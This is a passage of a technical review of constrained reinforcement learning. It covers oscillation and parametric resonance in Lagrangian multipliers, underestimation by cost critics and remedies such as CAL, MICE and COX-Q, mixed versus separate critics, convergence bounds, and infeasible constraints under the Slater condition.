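Baelde analyses a model with a single policy parameter θ. The return is −aθ²/2, so a measures its curvature, and the cost exceeds the limit by cθ + b, so c measures how strongly the policy affects the cost. Measuring θ and λ as deviations from the solution, one round is

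θ_{t+1} = (1 − η₁a) θ_t − η₁c λ_t,

λ_{t+1} = η₂c θ_t + λ_t.

In matrix form, with a semicolon between the rows, each round multiplies the vector (θ, λ) by

M = [1 − η₁a, −η₁c ; η₂c, 1].

The eigenvalues of M determine how deviations grow or shrink. Writing an eigenvalue as 1 + x gives

x² + η₁a x + η₁η₂c² = 0.

The solutions are complex, and the loop oscillates, when η₁²a² < 4η₁η₂c². Dividing by 4η₁²c² turns this into

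r > a²/(4c²).

With a = c = 1, the loop starts to oscillate at r = 0.25. The swings die out as long as η₂c² is less than a, but they take more periods to do so as r grows. With η₁η₂ = 0.0001, each swing is about 3% as large as the previous one at r = 1 and 75% as large at r = 100.

In the two-action problem, a = 0 and the threshold is zero, so no positive ratio is small enough to prevent oscillation. In a robot task, a and c are unknown, so a user cannot determine from the condition which r is safe.

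### A cost that changes over the day

Suppose the level of cost rises and falls periodically while the policy's influence on it stays constant. The optimal multiplier then does the same, and if the change is slow, λ follows it for any stable choice of step sizes. A change near the loop's natural frequency causes much larger swings in λ. With a = c = 1 and a cost level that varies by 0.1 in each direction, the optimal multiplier moves over a range of 0.2. Ignoring the constraint λ ≥ 0, λ itself swings over a range of 2.1 at r = 10 and 22 at r = 100 in the worst case.

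The policy's influence on cost may vary as well. A slightly higher bid buys a different amount of advertising at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m. The policy and multiplier updates can respond differently to this variation, because the policy update uses the cost critic's estimate and the multiplier update uses measured cost. A critic trained on several days of stored data may learn only the daily average, while measured cost reflects the actual change.

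An energy calculation shows why the difference matters. Let c_p be the sensitivity that the policy update uses and c_m the sensitivity in the measured cost. Define the energy of the deviations as V = η₂θ² + η₁λ². For very small steps, it changes at the rate

V′ = −2η₁η₂aθ² + 2η₁η₂(c_m − c_p)θλ.

The first term drains energy. If the two sensitivities are equal, the second term vanishes, and the oscillation cannot grow however strongly the environment varies. If they differ, the second term can add energy. In an oscillation, θ and λ are a quarter of a cycle apart, so their product varies at twice the natural frequency. A mismatch between the sensitivities that varies at that frequency can keep the second term positive. This is called parametric resonance, and a child uses it to drive a swing by standing and squatting twice per cycle.

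Let the two sensitivities vary by fractions ε_p and ε_m of their average. For small steps, the oscillation grows when

|ε_m − ε_p| > 2a/(c√r).

In Baelde's simulation with a = c = 1 and r = 100, the threshold was 0.18. Near r = 1 the threshold reaches 2, and two positive sensitivities always differ by less than that, so the resonance cannot occur below that ratio. In another simulation at r = 100, the deviations still died out when both sensitivities varied by 90%. When only the measured sensitivity varied by 90%, the deviations doubled about every 400 steps.

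Real traffic does not follow a perfect sine wave, which makes the resonance less likely. When Baelde spread the mismatch over a band of frequencies 32 times as wide as the loop's damping rate, the threshold more than tripled.

The resonance probably does not explain the oscillations in Safety Gym, where the environment's rules do not change in a cycle. With OmniSafe's default step sizes and c = 1, the environment would have to repeat about every 970 updates to cause the resonance, almost twice the length of the example run. PPO also refits its cost critic on fresh data every round. With a = c = 1, the critic would have to lag by nearly 30 rounds to cause the resonance, even if the sensitivity varied by 100%.

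### A test on a deep learning agent

Baelde tested the theory on SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a buffer of stored data. The agent chooses an action θ between 0 and 1, receives a reward of θ − θ²/2 and incurs a cost proportional to θ. The limit on the average cost is 0.3, so with a constant cost the best action is 0.3 and the optimal multiplier is 0.7.

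In the main comparison, the cost per unit of action varied as a sine wave with a period of about 240 steps. The buffer held 5,000 steps, or about 20 cycles, so the critic learned the average. The multiplier used the mean cost of the last ten steps, which followed the wave closely. Parametric resonance makes λ swing at half the wave's frequency, and Baelde counted a run as locked when the amplitude of that swing exceeded 0.4. With a constant cost, the amplitude was about 0.16 at r = 100.

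Baelde made predictions by measuring the agent's response in runs with a constant cost and putting the results into the linear model. Baelde recorded these predictions before reading the data.

| Agent | r | Variation in cost | Prediction | Locked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 40% | Locks | 10 of 10 |
| Standard | 10 | 40% | Does not lock | 0 of 10 |
| Standard | 10 | 80% | Locks | 9 of 10 |
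| Standard | 1 | 80% | Does not lock | 0 of 50 |
| With a proportional (PID) term | 100 | 40% | Locks | 0 of 10 |
| With a critic that tracks the wave | 1 to 100 | 40% or 80% | Does not lock | 0 of 75 |

The results for the standard agent at r = 100 and r = 10 each come from a single frequency. The runs with 80% variation used a lower cost limit of 0.15. For the agent in the last row, Baelde gave the cost critic the current phase of the wave and left the multiplier's data unchanged. Both updates then responded to the same variation, and none of the 75 runs locked.

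The prediction for the PID agent was wrong. The linear model predicted that the agent's proportional term would raise the threshold from 15% to 30%. The test used 40% variation, which is still above the threshold, so at least six of ten runs should have locked. None did, and across five frequencies only 2 of 50 runs locked, compared with 29 of 50 for the standard agent.

Baelde traced the failure to the rule that λ cannot be negative, which the linear model leaves out. Because the agent's average action was not zero, the wave also moved the cost level up and down. This alone should have made λ swing by 0.77 around its optimum of 0.7, so λ kept hitting zero. A simulation that included the rule predicted that 9 of 20 runs would lock in a follow-up experiment with weaker variation, but only 2 did. Clipping λ at zero could also promote the resonance. At three other frequencies, the standard agent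 locked in 5 to 7 of 10 runs, although the linear model predicted none.

Locking reduced the return. In the runs at r = 100, the standard agent's return fell from 0.248 with a constant cost to 0.227 at the main test frequency. The PID agent earned 0.232 and the agent with the better-informed critic earned 0.238. The average cost stayed below the limit in every group of runs, so the agents were too cautious overall. But this average is signed, so periods below the limit could offset periods of violation.

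The task is much simpler than robot control because actions don't affect later states, so the critics only have to predict an immediate reward and cost. The scalar model is exact for a network with many parameters only if the gradient of the cost is parallel to a principal direction of the Lagrangian's curvature. Baelde trained the policy with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because Adam would have changed the policy's effective step size during the run. The experiment therefore confirms the mechanism in a small agent with learned critics but does not show how often it occurs in practice.

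Baelde's main recommendation is to use the same cost estimate for both updates. The simplest way is to update the multiplier with the critic's prediction, but any constant error in that prediction shifts the limit. If the critic's estimate is 5 contacts too low, training aimed at 25 contacts settles at 30. A user can detect the error by comparing the critic's prediction with the measured cost, and correct for it by changing the target.

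### The conflict with the 2020 gain sweep

A high r is risky in Baelde's model, but Stooke and colleagues found that cost oscillations shrank and eventually vanished as they raised the multiplier's gain. Baelde calls the disagreement unresolved and did not repeat their experiment.

The linear model can produce both results. If the only error is a wrong starting λ and damping is weak, making the multiplier 100 times faster makes the cost swings ten times smaller, as in the oscillator equation. The swings still die out at about the same rate per update, because the damping comes almost entirely from the policy's step size. But if a steady disturbance acts at the loop's natural frequency, the size of the cost swings is proportional to √r, so the same change makes them ten times larger.

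The effect of a fast multiplier therefore depends on what disturbs the loop. Baelde suggests that in the 2020 experiment the disturbances came from the policy's improvement, at frequencies that did not depend on the gain. Raising the gain raises the loop's natural frequency, eventually beyond the range of the disturbances. If Baelde is right, the oscillations should grow with the gain, peak and then shrink. Repeating the 2020 sweep over a wide enough range of gains would test this.

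### Measured sensitivity to the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate in two SafeRL-Kit methods that learn from stored data. One is a standard Lagrangian method, and the other, Feasible Actor-Critic, uses a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. Higher learning rates could sharply reduce performance, especially for Feasible Actor-Critic, and oscillations in the multiplier disturbed the learning curves. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's.

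Their slow default did not guarantee safety. In a task that limited a four-legged robot's speed, the standard Lagrangian method's final policies incurred a cost in 27% of steps, compared with 95% for an unconstrained method. Feasible Actor-Critic used the same multiplier learning rate and incurred a cost in 1% of steps, so the learning rate alone does not explain the standard method's violations.

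Old data may be part of why fast multipliers cause trouble in such methods. SAC normally updates its policy after every environment step, so the multiplier gets only one new cost sample per update. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports early experiments that instead updated the multipliers very often on large sets of stored samples, many of them from older policies. The multipliers overshot significantly and had trouble settling. Pausing policy updates to collect a fresh batch avoids old data but makes SAC much less sample-efficient.

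## Cost critics that underestimate: what happens when gradients are not exact

SAC-Lagrangian also trains its cost critic on stored data, and its policy update depends on the critic's predictions. The main convergence theorems assume that such predictions are exact. In experiments published since 2024, deep cost critics have consistently underestimated the cost that the policy goes on to incur.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

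Suppose a program estimates the cost of each new policy from 30 episodes, with a standard error of 7 contacts. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 rounds reduces the standard error to about 0.7 contacts. If the estimates are also 5 contacts too low on average, more rounds will not reduce that bias.

The multiplier adds these errors up. With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 rounds of noise move λ up or down by about 0.7, while the bias lowers it by 5. After 10,000 rounds, the figures would be 7 and 500. In a real run, the policy reacts long before that, and the bias effectively shifts the cost limit.

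PPO-Lagrangian partly avoids this problem because it updates its multiplier from measured episode costs, so the multiplier can rise to offset an error in the cost critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a form of SAC-Lagrangian that uses the critic to update both the policy and the multiplier. In that form, if the true discounted cost is 3, the limit is 2.5 and the critic predicts 2, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

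Wu and colleagues point out that estimation errors do less harm in a reward critic than in a cost critic. If a reward critic overrates every action by 10, the ranking of the actions stays the same and the policy still improves. But the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the size of that estimate matters, not just how it ranks the actions.

The power-grid controller in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) therefore updates its multiplier from a separate cost estimate. But the policy and the multiplier then respond to different estimates, and this kind of mismatch can cause resonance.

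### How minimising cost selects the underestimates

Suppose an agent is looking for the lowest-cost action among A, B and C, whose true costs are 10, 11 and 12. The critic's estimate for each action is either 3 too low or 3 too high, with equal probability and independently of the others, so the errors for any single action average zero. The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

| Critic's errors | Probability | Action taken | Estimated cost | True cost |
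|---|---|---|---|---|
| A too low | 1/2 | A | 7 | 10 |
| A too high, B too low | 1/4 | B | 8 | 11 |
| A and B too high, C too low | 1/8 | C | 9 | 12 |
| All too high | 1/8 | A | 13 | 10 |
| Average | | | 8.25 | 10.5 |

On average, the critic predicts a cost of 8.25 for the chosen action, but the true cost is 10.5. Seven times out of eight, the agent takes an action whose cost the critic has underestimated. With ten actions of similar cost, the gap would grow from 2.25 to almost the full 3. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the equivalent effect for rewards in 1993, where an agent that maximises reward tends to take actions whose value its critic overestimates.

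In the primal-dual loop, the policy maximises Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R and Q_C are the predictions of the reward and cost critics. At λ = 0, errors in Q_C do not affect the policy's choice of action. They matter more as λ rises, so the selection effect is strongest when λ is high.

The way critics learn then spreads the error. A critic usually fits its prediction for one step to a target that includes its own prediction for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. For cost, the target is

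c + γQ_C(s′, a′),

where c is the cost just incurred and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy favours a′ partly because its predicted cost is low, so the target tends to be too low, and the critic passes the error back to earlier states. If selection lowers each prediction in a target by 0.02, the errors build up until Q_C is too low by 0.02γ/(1 − γ), or 1.98 at γ = 0.99. In Safety Gym, where the limit is about 2.5 in discounted cost, a robot that makes 44 evenly spread contacts per episode would then appear to respect it.

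SAC normally guards against overestimating reward by training two reward critics and using the lower prediction. To guard against underestimating cost, it would train two cost critics and use the higher prediction, but OmniSafe's code for this type of agent builds only one cost critic.

### CAL: adding a margin for uncertainty

At various points in training, Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian's current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the cost critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did badly at staying within the limit.

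Wu and colleagues trained several existing methods on a hopping robot and a button-pressing task, with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step. The extra updates on the same data increased reward but did not improve constraint satisfaction.

Their own algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. It then uses an upper estimate,

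Q_UCB = mean + k × standard deviation,

where both statistics are taken across the critics. For example, if four critics predict 20, 24, 26 and 30, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.6. With k = 0.5, the setting for all but one of the tasks, the upper estimate is 26.8. With k = 2 it is 32.2. The critics tend to disagree most about situations that are rare in the data, so the margin is largest there.

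Both the policy and the multiplier use this estimate. The drawback is that it also rules out policies that are safe but unfamiliar, and some of those may earn more reward. CAL's second component, an augmented Lagrangian, is meant to recover that reward. It replaces λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + c(Q_UCB − d)),

where c is now a fixed coefficient, usually 10. At λ = 1, an estimate 0.05 above the limit raises the weight on cost to 1.5, and an estimate 0.05 below lowers it to 0.5. This damps oscillation, so the policy keeps returning to similar states, the critics come to agree about them and the margin shrinks. In the tests on the hopping robot and the button task, the upper estimate gradually approached the true cost.

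Removing either component made the results worse. Setting k = 0 increased violations significantly, and on two button tasks even the final policies exceeded the limit. A very large k reduced both cost and reward. Setting c = 0 made performance oscillate severely. Averaged over six seeds, the full method learned faster than three other methods that reuse data. It matched the rewards of the best methods that need fresh data, while using far fewer samples and violating the limit less during training.

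Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where the policy bid for advertisers who had each set a target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in much more in payments than SAC with a PID multiplier (226 against 58 in normalised units), but its rate of missed targets was only somewhat lower (17% against 23%).

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. If none of the critics has been trained on data in which a robot hits a hazard, they may all predict a cost near zero, and the margin will then be near zero too. This probably happened early in training on the button task, where costs are rare and the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost.

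### Underestimation without stored data

Methods that train only on fresh data also have this problem. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared predicted and true costs for CPO and the PID Lagrangian, estimating each true value from 1,000 episodes. Both methods' critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost in several environments.

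Gao and colleagues again attribute the underestimation to the selection of low estimates. For policies that change by small gradient steps, their argument assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that exact costs would have produced. Delay is another possible cause, because a critic fitted to earlier behaviour will also predict too low a cost while a robot is learning to move faster and its cost is rising. The comparison with true costs does not distinguish between these two causes.

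Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where the robot recently got into trouble. One round works as follows:

1. **Store unsafe states.** The program records the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed by a random projection that roughly preserves distances.
2. **Compare.** For each new state, it finds the ten nearest states in memory. A stored state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum.
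3. **Add.** The critic learns from the real cost plus β times the intrinsic cost.
4. **Correct β.** If the critic's prediction is below the cost measured along recent trajectories, β goes up. If it is above, β goes down.

Before normalisation, a state identical to ten stored states has an intrinsic cost of 3.2. The cost falls to 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and to 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The extra cost is therefore concentrated around known hazards.

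Gao and colleagues added MICE to both CPO and the PID Lagrangian and tested them on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit. They trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. On the navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations with similar or higher reward. On the speed-limit tasks, it kept the cost within the cost limit throughout training. The gap between predicted and true cost shrank towards zero.

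When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimated cost of every state, so it gives the policy no information about which states are dangerous. They also tried taking the higher of two cost critics, which reduced the underestimation on two goal tasks but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the two networks making similar errors.

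MICE proves that its cost estimates converge to the true optimal values, but only for a lookup table and with infinitely many visits to every state and action. Ordinary cost learning also converges under those conditions. The proof also requires the intrinsic cost to disappear eventually, so the rule for β includes a factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. At γ = 0.99 this factor is below 1% by the 500th update, so the correction fades even if the neural network's estimates are still biased.

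### Better exploration or better estimates

An agent that reuses old data can explore more boldly than its policy would, which might also explain violations during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both exploration and estimation. Optimistic exploration shifts each action towards those that might earn more reward than the critics currently predict. In states where the predicted cost exceeds the limit, the paper's algorithm, COX-Q, removes any part of the shift that would raise cost or lower reward. It also shortens the shift to keep the predicted cost within the limit where possible. If 0.5 of the cost budget remains and each unit of shift adds 0.25 to the predicted cost, the shift can be at most 2 units.

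COX-Q's five cost critics each predict a distribution of possible costs as a list of quantiles. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles and can discard some of the lowest before averaging. For example, if the quantiles are 2, 8, 10, 11 and 14, discarding the lowest raises the average from 9 to 10.75. Li and colleagues discarded low quantiles only in the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, where costs are sparse, they averaged only the upper part of the distribution.

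The COX-Q results suggest that estimation is the main problem when costs are sparse. Across five navigation tasks with ten seeds each, the cost critics underestimated costs early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit during that period. COX-Q's bias then converged to zero, while the other methods were unstable or too cautious. Removing the exploration rule made little difference in navigation, because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps. But in the speed-limit tasks, the rule kept training costs within the budget.

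Li and colleagues also trained a simulated car for 512,000 steps in three traffic scenarios and tested each final policy for 2,000 episodes. "Unsafe events" in the table are collisions and departures from the road.

| Scenario and measure | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions in tests | 194 | 186 | 99 |
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
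| Intersection: collisions in tests | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 1,755 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction: collisions in tests | 55 | 36 | 21 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions of the three methods, and CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Each crash had a cost of 10, so the strict limit of 0.01 per episode allowed one crash in 1,000 episodes. At the intersection, COX-Q's car crashed or left the road 14 times in 2,000 episodes, seven times the permitted rate.

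CAL ran with one update per environment step in these tests, although Wu and colleagues had mostly used 20. Li and colleagues found that frequent updates quickly made CAL too cautious when costs were either 0 or 1. In their speed-limit tasks, Wu and colleagues had used the robot's actual speed as the cost, which gives the critics information at every step. The right margin therefore depends on how often costs occur, and a setting that corrects the bias in one task may overcorrect it in another.

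### One critic for the mixture or one for each part

All these methods train separate critics for reward and cost. A simpler design, used by RCPO (2018), trains a single critic on the penalized reward r − λc. This introduces another bias, because the critic's target changes whenever the multiplier λ does.

Suppose λ rises by 0.035 per round, as it does in SafePO while the cost stays above the limit. For an action with a discounted cost of 5, the correct mixed value falls by 0.175 per round. If the critic closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, its estimate ends up about 1.6 too high, and the policy trains as if λ still had its value from nine rounds earlier. This error favours costly actions while λ is rising and penalises them too heavily while λ is falling. With RCPO's very slow multiplier, the error would be tiny.

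*Why Dedicated Critics*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proves that this drift biases a mixed critic but not separate critics. A separate cost critic learns from c + γQ_C, which does not contain λ, and the current multiplier is used only in the policy update. In the paper's test on a realistic power system with several constraints, the agent with separate critics satisfied the constraints and the one with a mixed critic failed.

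The design is older than the proof. In 2021, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* used one critic for the main objective and one for each constraint, so that changes in the multipliers would not rescale what the critics had to learn. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) trains four critics for a battery controller: one for reward, two for voltage violations and one for overloaded lines.

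Separating the critics removes only the drift. Wu and colleagues measured underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian, which already had a separate cost critic. The underestimation persists because the policy update favors actions with low cost estimates even when λ is constant.

### How small the error must be

The bound for sampled NPG-PD has one term that shrinks with training and another that depends on ε_bias and does not shrink. In Ding and colleagues' analysis, reducing the first term to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1 if we ignore constants.

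More recent theorems cover more realistic critics, but their bounds still include approximation error. *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic* (Satheesh, Barman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a primal-dual method with a multi-layer neural network as its critic. Part of the error shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so reducing that part tenfold takes 10,000 times as much training. The approximation errors from the policy and the critic remain. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (2026) obtains a faster rate, with total regret and violation growing as √T, but its bounds also include approximation errors.

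Guarantees for the last iterate are even stricter. Lu and colleagues compared how small the irreducible error, ε_bias, must be in four results for the final policy to come within ε of the optimum. One is for a 2026 method by Washim Mondal and Vaneet Aggarwal. The other three apply to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features.

| Method | Largest permitted ε_bias | At ε = 0.1 |
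|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | ε⁴ | 0.0001 |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | ε⁶ | 0.000001 |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

These figures leave out constants. Halving ε makes the requirement 16 times stricter in the first row and 65,536 times stricter in the last. Deep learning usually uses 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish 1 from 1 + 10⁻⁸.

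A cost critic that underestimates discounted cost by 0.5, or about 5 contacts per episode, has a squared error of 0.25. As a rough comparison, that is 2,500 times the most lenient allowance in the table if ε_bias is a mean squared error, as in the NPG-PD theorem. This comparison favors the theory, because ε_bias measures the error of the best fit that the functions allow, and a trained critic's error may be much larger.

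### An error term without a sign

The theory predicts part of this failure, since it implies that a biased estimate leaves an error that further training cannot remove. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when extra updates raised reward but did not improve safety.

The bounds depend on the size of the critic's error but not its direction, so a critic that is 0.5 too high gets the same guarantee as one that is 0.5 too low. In training, overestimating the cost makes the robot too cautious, while underestimating it makes the robot break the limit. Policy updates make underestimation more likely because they shift the policy toward actions with low predicted cost.

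ε_bias can be zero even when the agent underestimates costs. In the example with actions A, B and C, a lookup table can store the costs 10, 11 and 12 exactly, so ε_bias is zero. The agent still underestimates the cost of its chosen action by 2.25 on average, because it chooses before the noise has averaged out. The sampled version of NPG-PD estimates values from trajectory rollouts, whereas a deep critic that bootstraps from its own predictions can feed these underestimates back into later estimates.

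A theory can include the sign. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does so for agents that learn from a fixed data set. Its critics minimise

2E + A for reward and 2E − A for cost.

Here E measures how badly a candidate function fits the recorded transitions, and A measures how much higher, on average, its values are for the policy's actions than for the recorded ones. Among functions that fit about equally well, the algorithm therefore selects a reward function that gives the policy's actions low values relative to the recorded ones and a cost function that gives them high relative values, so both estimates are pessimistic. Learning from a fixed set of transitions is simpler than ordinary training, where each new policy also changes the critic's training data.

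## An impossible constraint: multipliers when no policy is strictly feasible

If no policy can meet a limit, the trained policy will break it even when the critics are accurate. Julien Roy and colleagues tested this case in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2022), a paper on training video-game characters. They required an agent never to touch the ground.

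### An agent that may not touch the ground

The agent moves around an arena and earns reward for reaching a green tile. It can jump, but it always comes down. It was trained with SAC-Lagrangian, with a cost of 1 for each step in which it showed the forbidden behaviour. The cost limit was impossible to meet for the first 7.5 million steps and feasible for the last 2.5 million.

With the standard multiplier, λ kept climbing, the critic's loss diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. The published settings for this arena update the multiplier once every 2,000 steps, so λ rose for 3,750 updates and then had 1,250 in which it could fall. If all the updates were the same size, λ could have fallen by only a third of its rise.

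The critics' targets do not contain λ, so the multiplier can only have disrupted the critics through the policy. Roy and colleagues attribute this to increasingly large policy updates, and the critics probably could not adapt fast enough. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already described this risk for agents that must reach a minimum reward. Such an agent violates the constraint until it has learned the task, so λ grows from the start, and most actor-critic methods are sensitive to large values.

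PPO-Lagrangian's failure would be harder to notice, because dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ keeps it from growing with λ. In SafePO, λ rises by about 0.035 per round, so an unreachable limit would raise it to about 17.5 in 500 rounds. The reward would then make up about 5% of the policy update.

### How the margin holds the multiplier down

As before, let π̄ be a policy with margin ξ, and let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at multiplier λ. Since π̄ is one of those policies,

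D(λ) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λξ.

The loop searches for λ*, the minimizer of D. Since D(λ*) = J_R*, the inequality gives the earlier bound, λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π̄))/ξ. Ding and colleagues prove a slightly more general result: any multiplier with D(λ) ≤ a is at most (a − J_R(π̄))/ξ, so nearly optimal multipliers are bounded too.

Suppose the best policy within the limit earns 25 more than the cautious one. The bound on λ* is then 25 when ξ = 1 and 2,500 when ξ = 0.01. At 0.035 per round, λ would take about 700 rounds to reach 25 and 71,000 to reach 2,500. The true λ* may be far lower, but the guarantee must cover the worst case, so the guaranteed convergence rate is slower when ξ is small.

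With several constraints, a policy's margin is its smallest slack across them. A robot that stays 20 contacts below its hazard limit but only 0.1 below its speed limit has a margin of 0.1. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the Slater constant as the largest margin of any feasible policy.

### A limit of zero

A cost that counts collisions cannot be negative. If its limit is zero, the Slater condition fails even when some policy never collides, because the condition requires a policy with an expected cost of −ξ or less for some ξ > 0.

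Duality survives in a finite CMDP, because the problem is a linear programme in the visit frequencies. A linear programme with a feasible solution and a finite optimum has no duality gap, whether or not any solution is strictly feasible. A finite optimal multiplier therefore exists, but the bound on it is gone. For the robot that chooses between the direct policy (return 24, 50 contacts) and the detour (return 10, no contacts), a limit of zero gives

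D(λ) = max(24 − 50λ, 10).

This equals 10 for every λ ≥ 0.28, so all those multipliers are optimal. If the values are exact, upward drift in the multiplier does no harm here, because the detour is the best response to every λ above 0.28.

With a continuous range of actions, there may be no finite optimal multiplier. Suppose a throttle setting a between 0 and 1 has reward √a and cost a. For λ of at least ½, the best response is a = 1/(4λ²). The cost is 0.01 at λ = 5 and 0.0001 at λ = 50, and no finite multiplier brings it to zero.

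Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that under a zero limit the learned multiplier can only increase. They trained agents on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with this limit, for 20 million steps with five seeds, and kept SafePO's default settings for the existing algorithms. The table shows the results for the Point robot on the goal task with the most hazards.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes with no cost |
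|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PID Lagrangian | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

No algorithm came close to zero cost. Wagner and colleagues attribute the Lagrangian methods' results to their sensitivity to the starting multiplier, with small values permitting unsafe behaviour and large ones making the agent too cautious. But the policy update must matter as well, because PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian used the same starting value and learning rate for λ, yet one was unsafe and the other earned almost no reward.

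SB-TRPO has no multiplier. Each update aims for 75% of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. In a finite problem, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost, even if that is above zero, so its target remains well defined when no policy can meet the limit.

An engineer could restore strict feasibility by allowing some cost. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit to 15 for the other algorithms, those agents became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

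### Impossible, undiscovered or barely possible

A cost that stays above the limit can have different causes, and the multiplier update responds to all of them in the same way.

| Situation | What the theorems assume | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| No policy meets the limit | The Slater condition rules this out. | λ rises until training ends or it reaches a cap. |
| A policy meets the limit, but the network cannot represent it or training has not found it | A softmax table can represent or closely approximate every policy; results for networks add an error term. | λ rises in the same way, because the program only sees a cost above the limit. |
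| A policy meets the limit by an unknown margin | The user supplies ξ, which sets the cap on λ. | OmniSafe sets no cap by default; some other methods use a fixed number. |

If the lowest possible cost is 30 and the limit is 25, raising λ by 1 lowers every policy's Lagrangian by at least 5. D(λ) therefore falls without bound as λ grows, and λ has no finite value to converge to.

Roy and colleagues used their impossible constraint to imitate the second situation, in which a good policy exists but takes a long time to discover. Their other experiments include a real case of this. They first tried fixed penalties, training one agent for 3 million steps with each combination of weights. With two constraints, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that did the task well and stayed within the limits. With three constraints, none of 343 did. But another of their methods, trained for 10 million steps,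 later solved the task while satisfying the same three constraints and two more. Failing to find a policy that meets the constraints is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

When the margin is unknown, a cap on λ can cause violations. In the two-policy example with a limit of 25, the optimal multiplier is 0.28. If the user caps λ at 0.2, the direct policy scores 24 − 50 × 0.2 = 14 against the detour's 10, and the robot keeps making 50 contacts however long it trains. P3O, one of the algorithms that Wagner and colleagues tested, has this risk because it raises its multiplier linearly to a fixed upper bound.

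A user can estimate ξ by training a policy only to reduce cost and measuring how far below the limit it stays. Suppose the policy averages 20 contacts against a limit of 25, with a standard error of 7. The estimated margin is 5, but the true margin could easily be −5 or 15. Even a precise measurement gives only a lower bound on the best margin, since another policy may have a lower cost.

In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), the learner receives one strictly feasible policy and its margin, but does not know the largest margin that any policy achieves. A cap on the multiplier based on the known margin is never too low, but it may be much higher than necessary.

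The margin also limits how much a user can tighten a constraint for safety. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the limit early in training and relaxes it as training goes on. Its analysis guarantees a solution to the tightened problem only when the tightening is no larger than the margin. According to its formulas, if the margin is halved, this guarantee begins after roughly 500 times as many episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

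### How mild the condition is in practice

Ding and colleagues call the Slater condition mild, which fits Safety Gym, where a parked robot satisfies it. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (November 2026) still calls the condition mild. The paper's bounds on regret and violation are inversely proportional to the Slater margin, so they can be very large even when the condition holds.

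When a constraint requires the agent to achieve something, doing nothing won't satisfy it. In the arena, the agent had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, and in some runs it also had to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Knowing a strictly feasible policy for those runs would mean having already solved the task.

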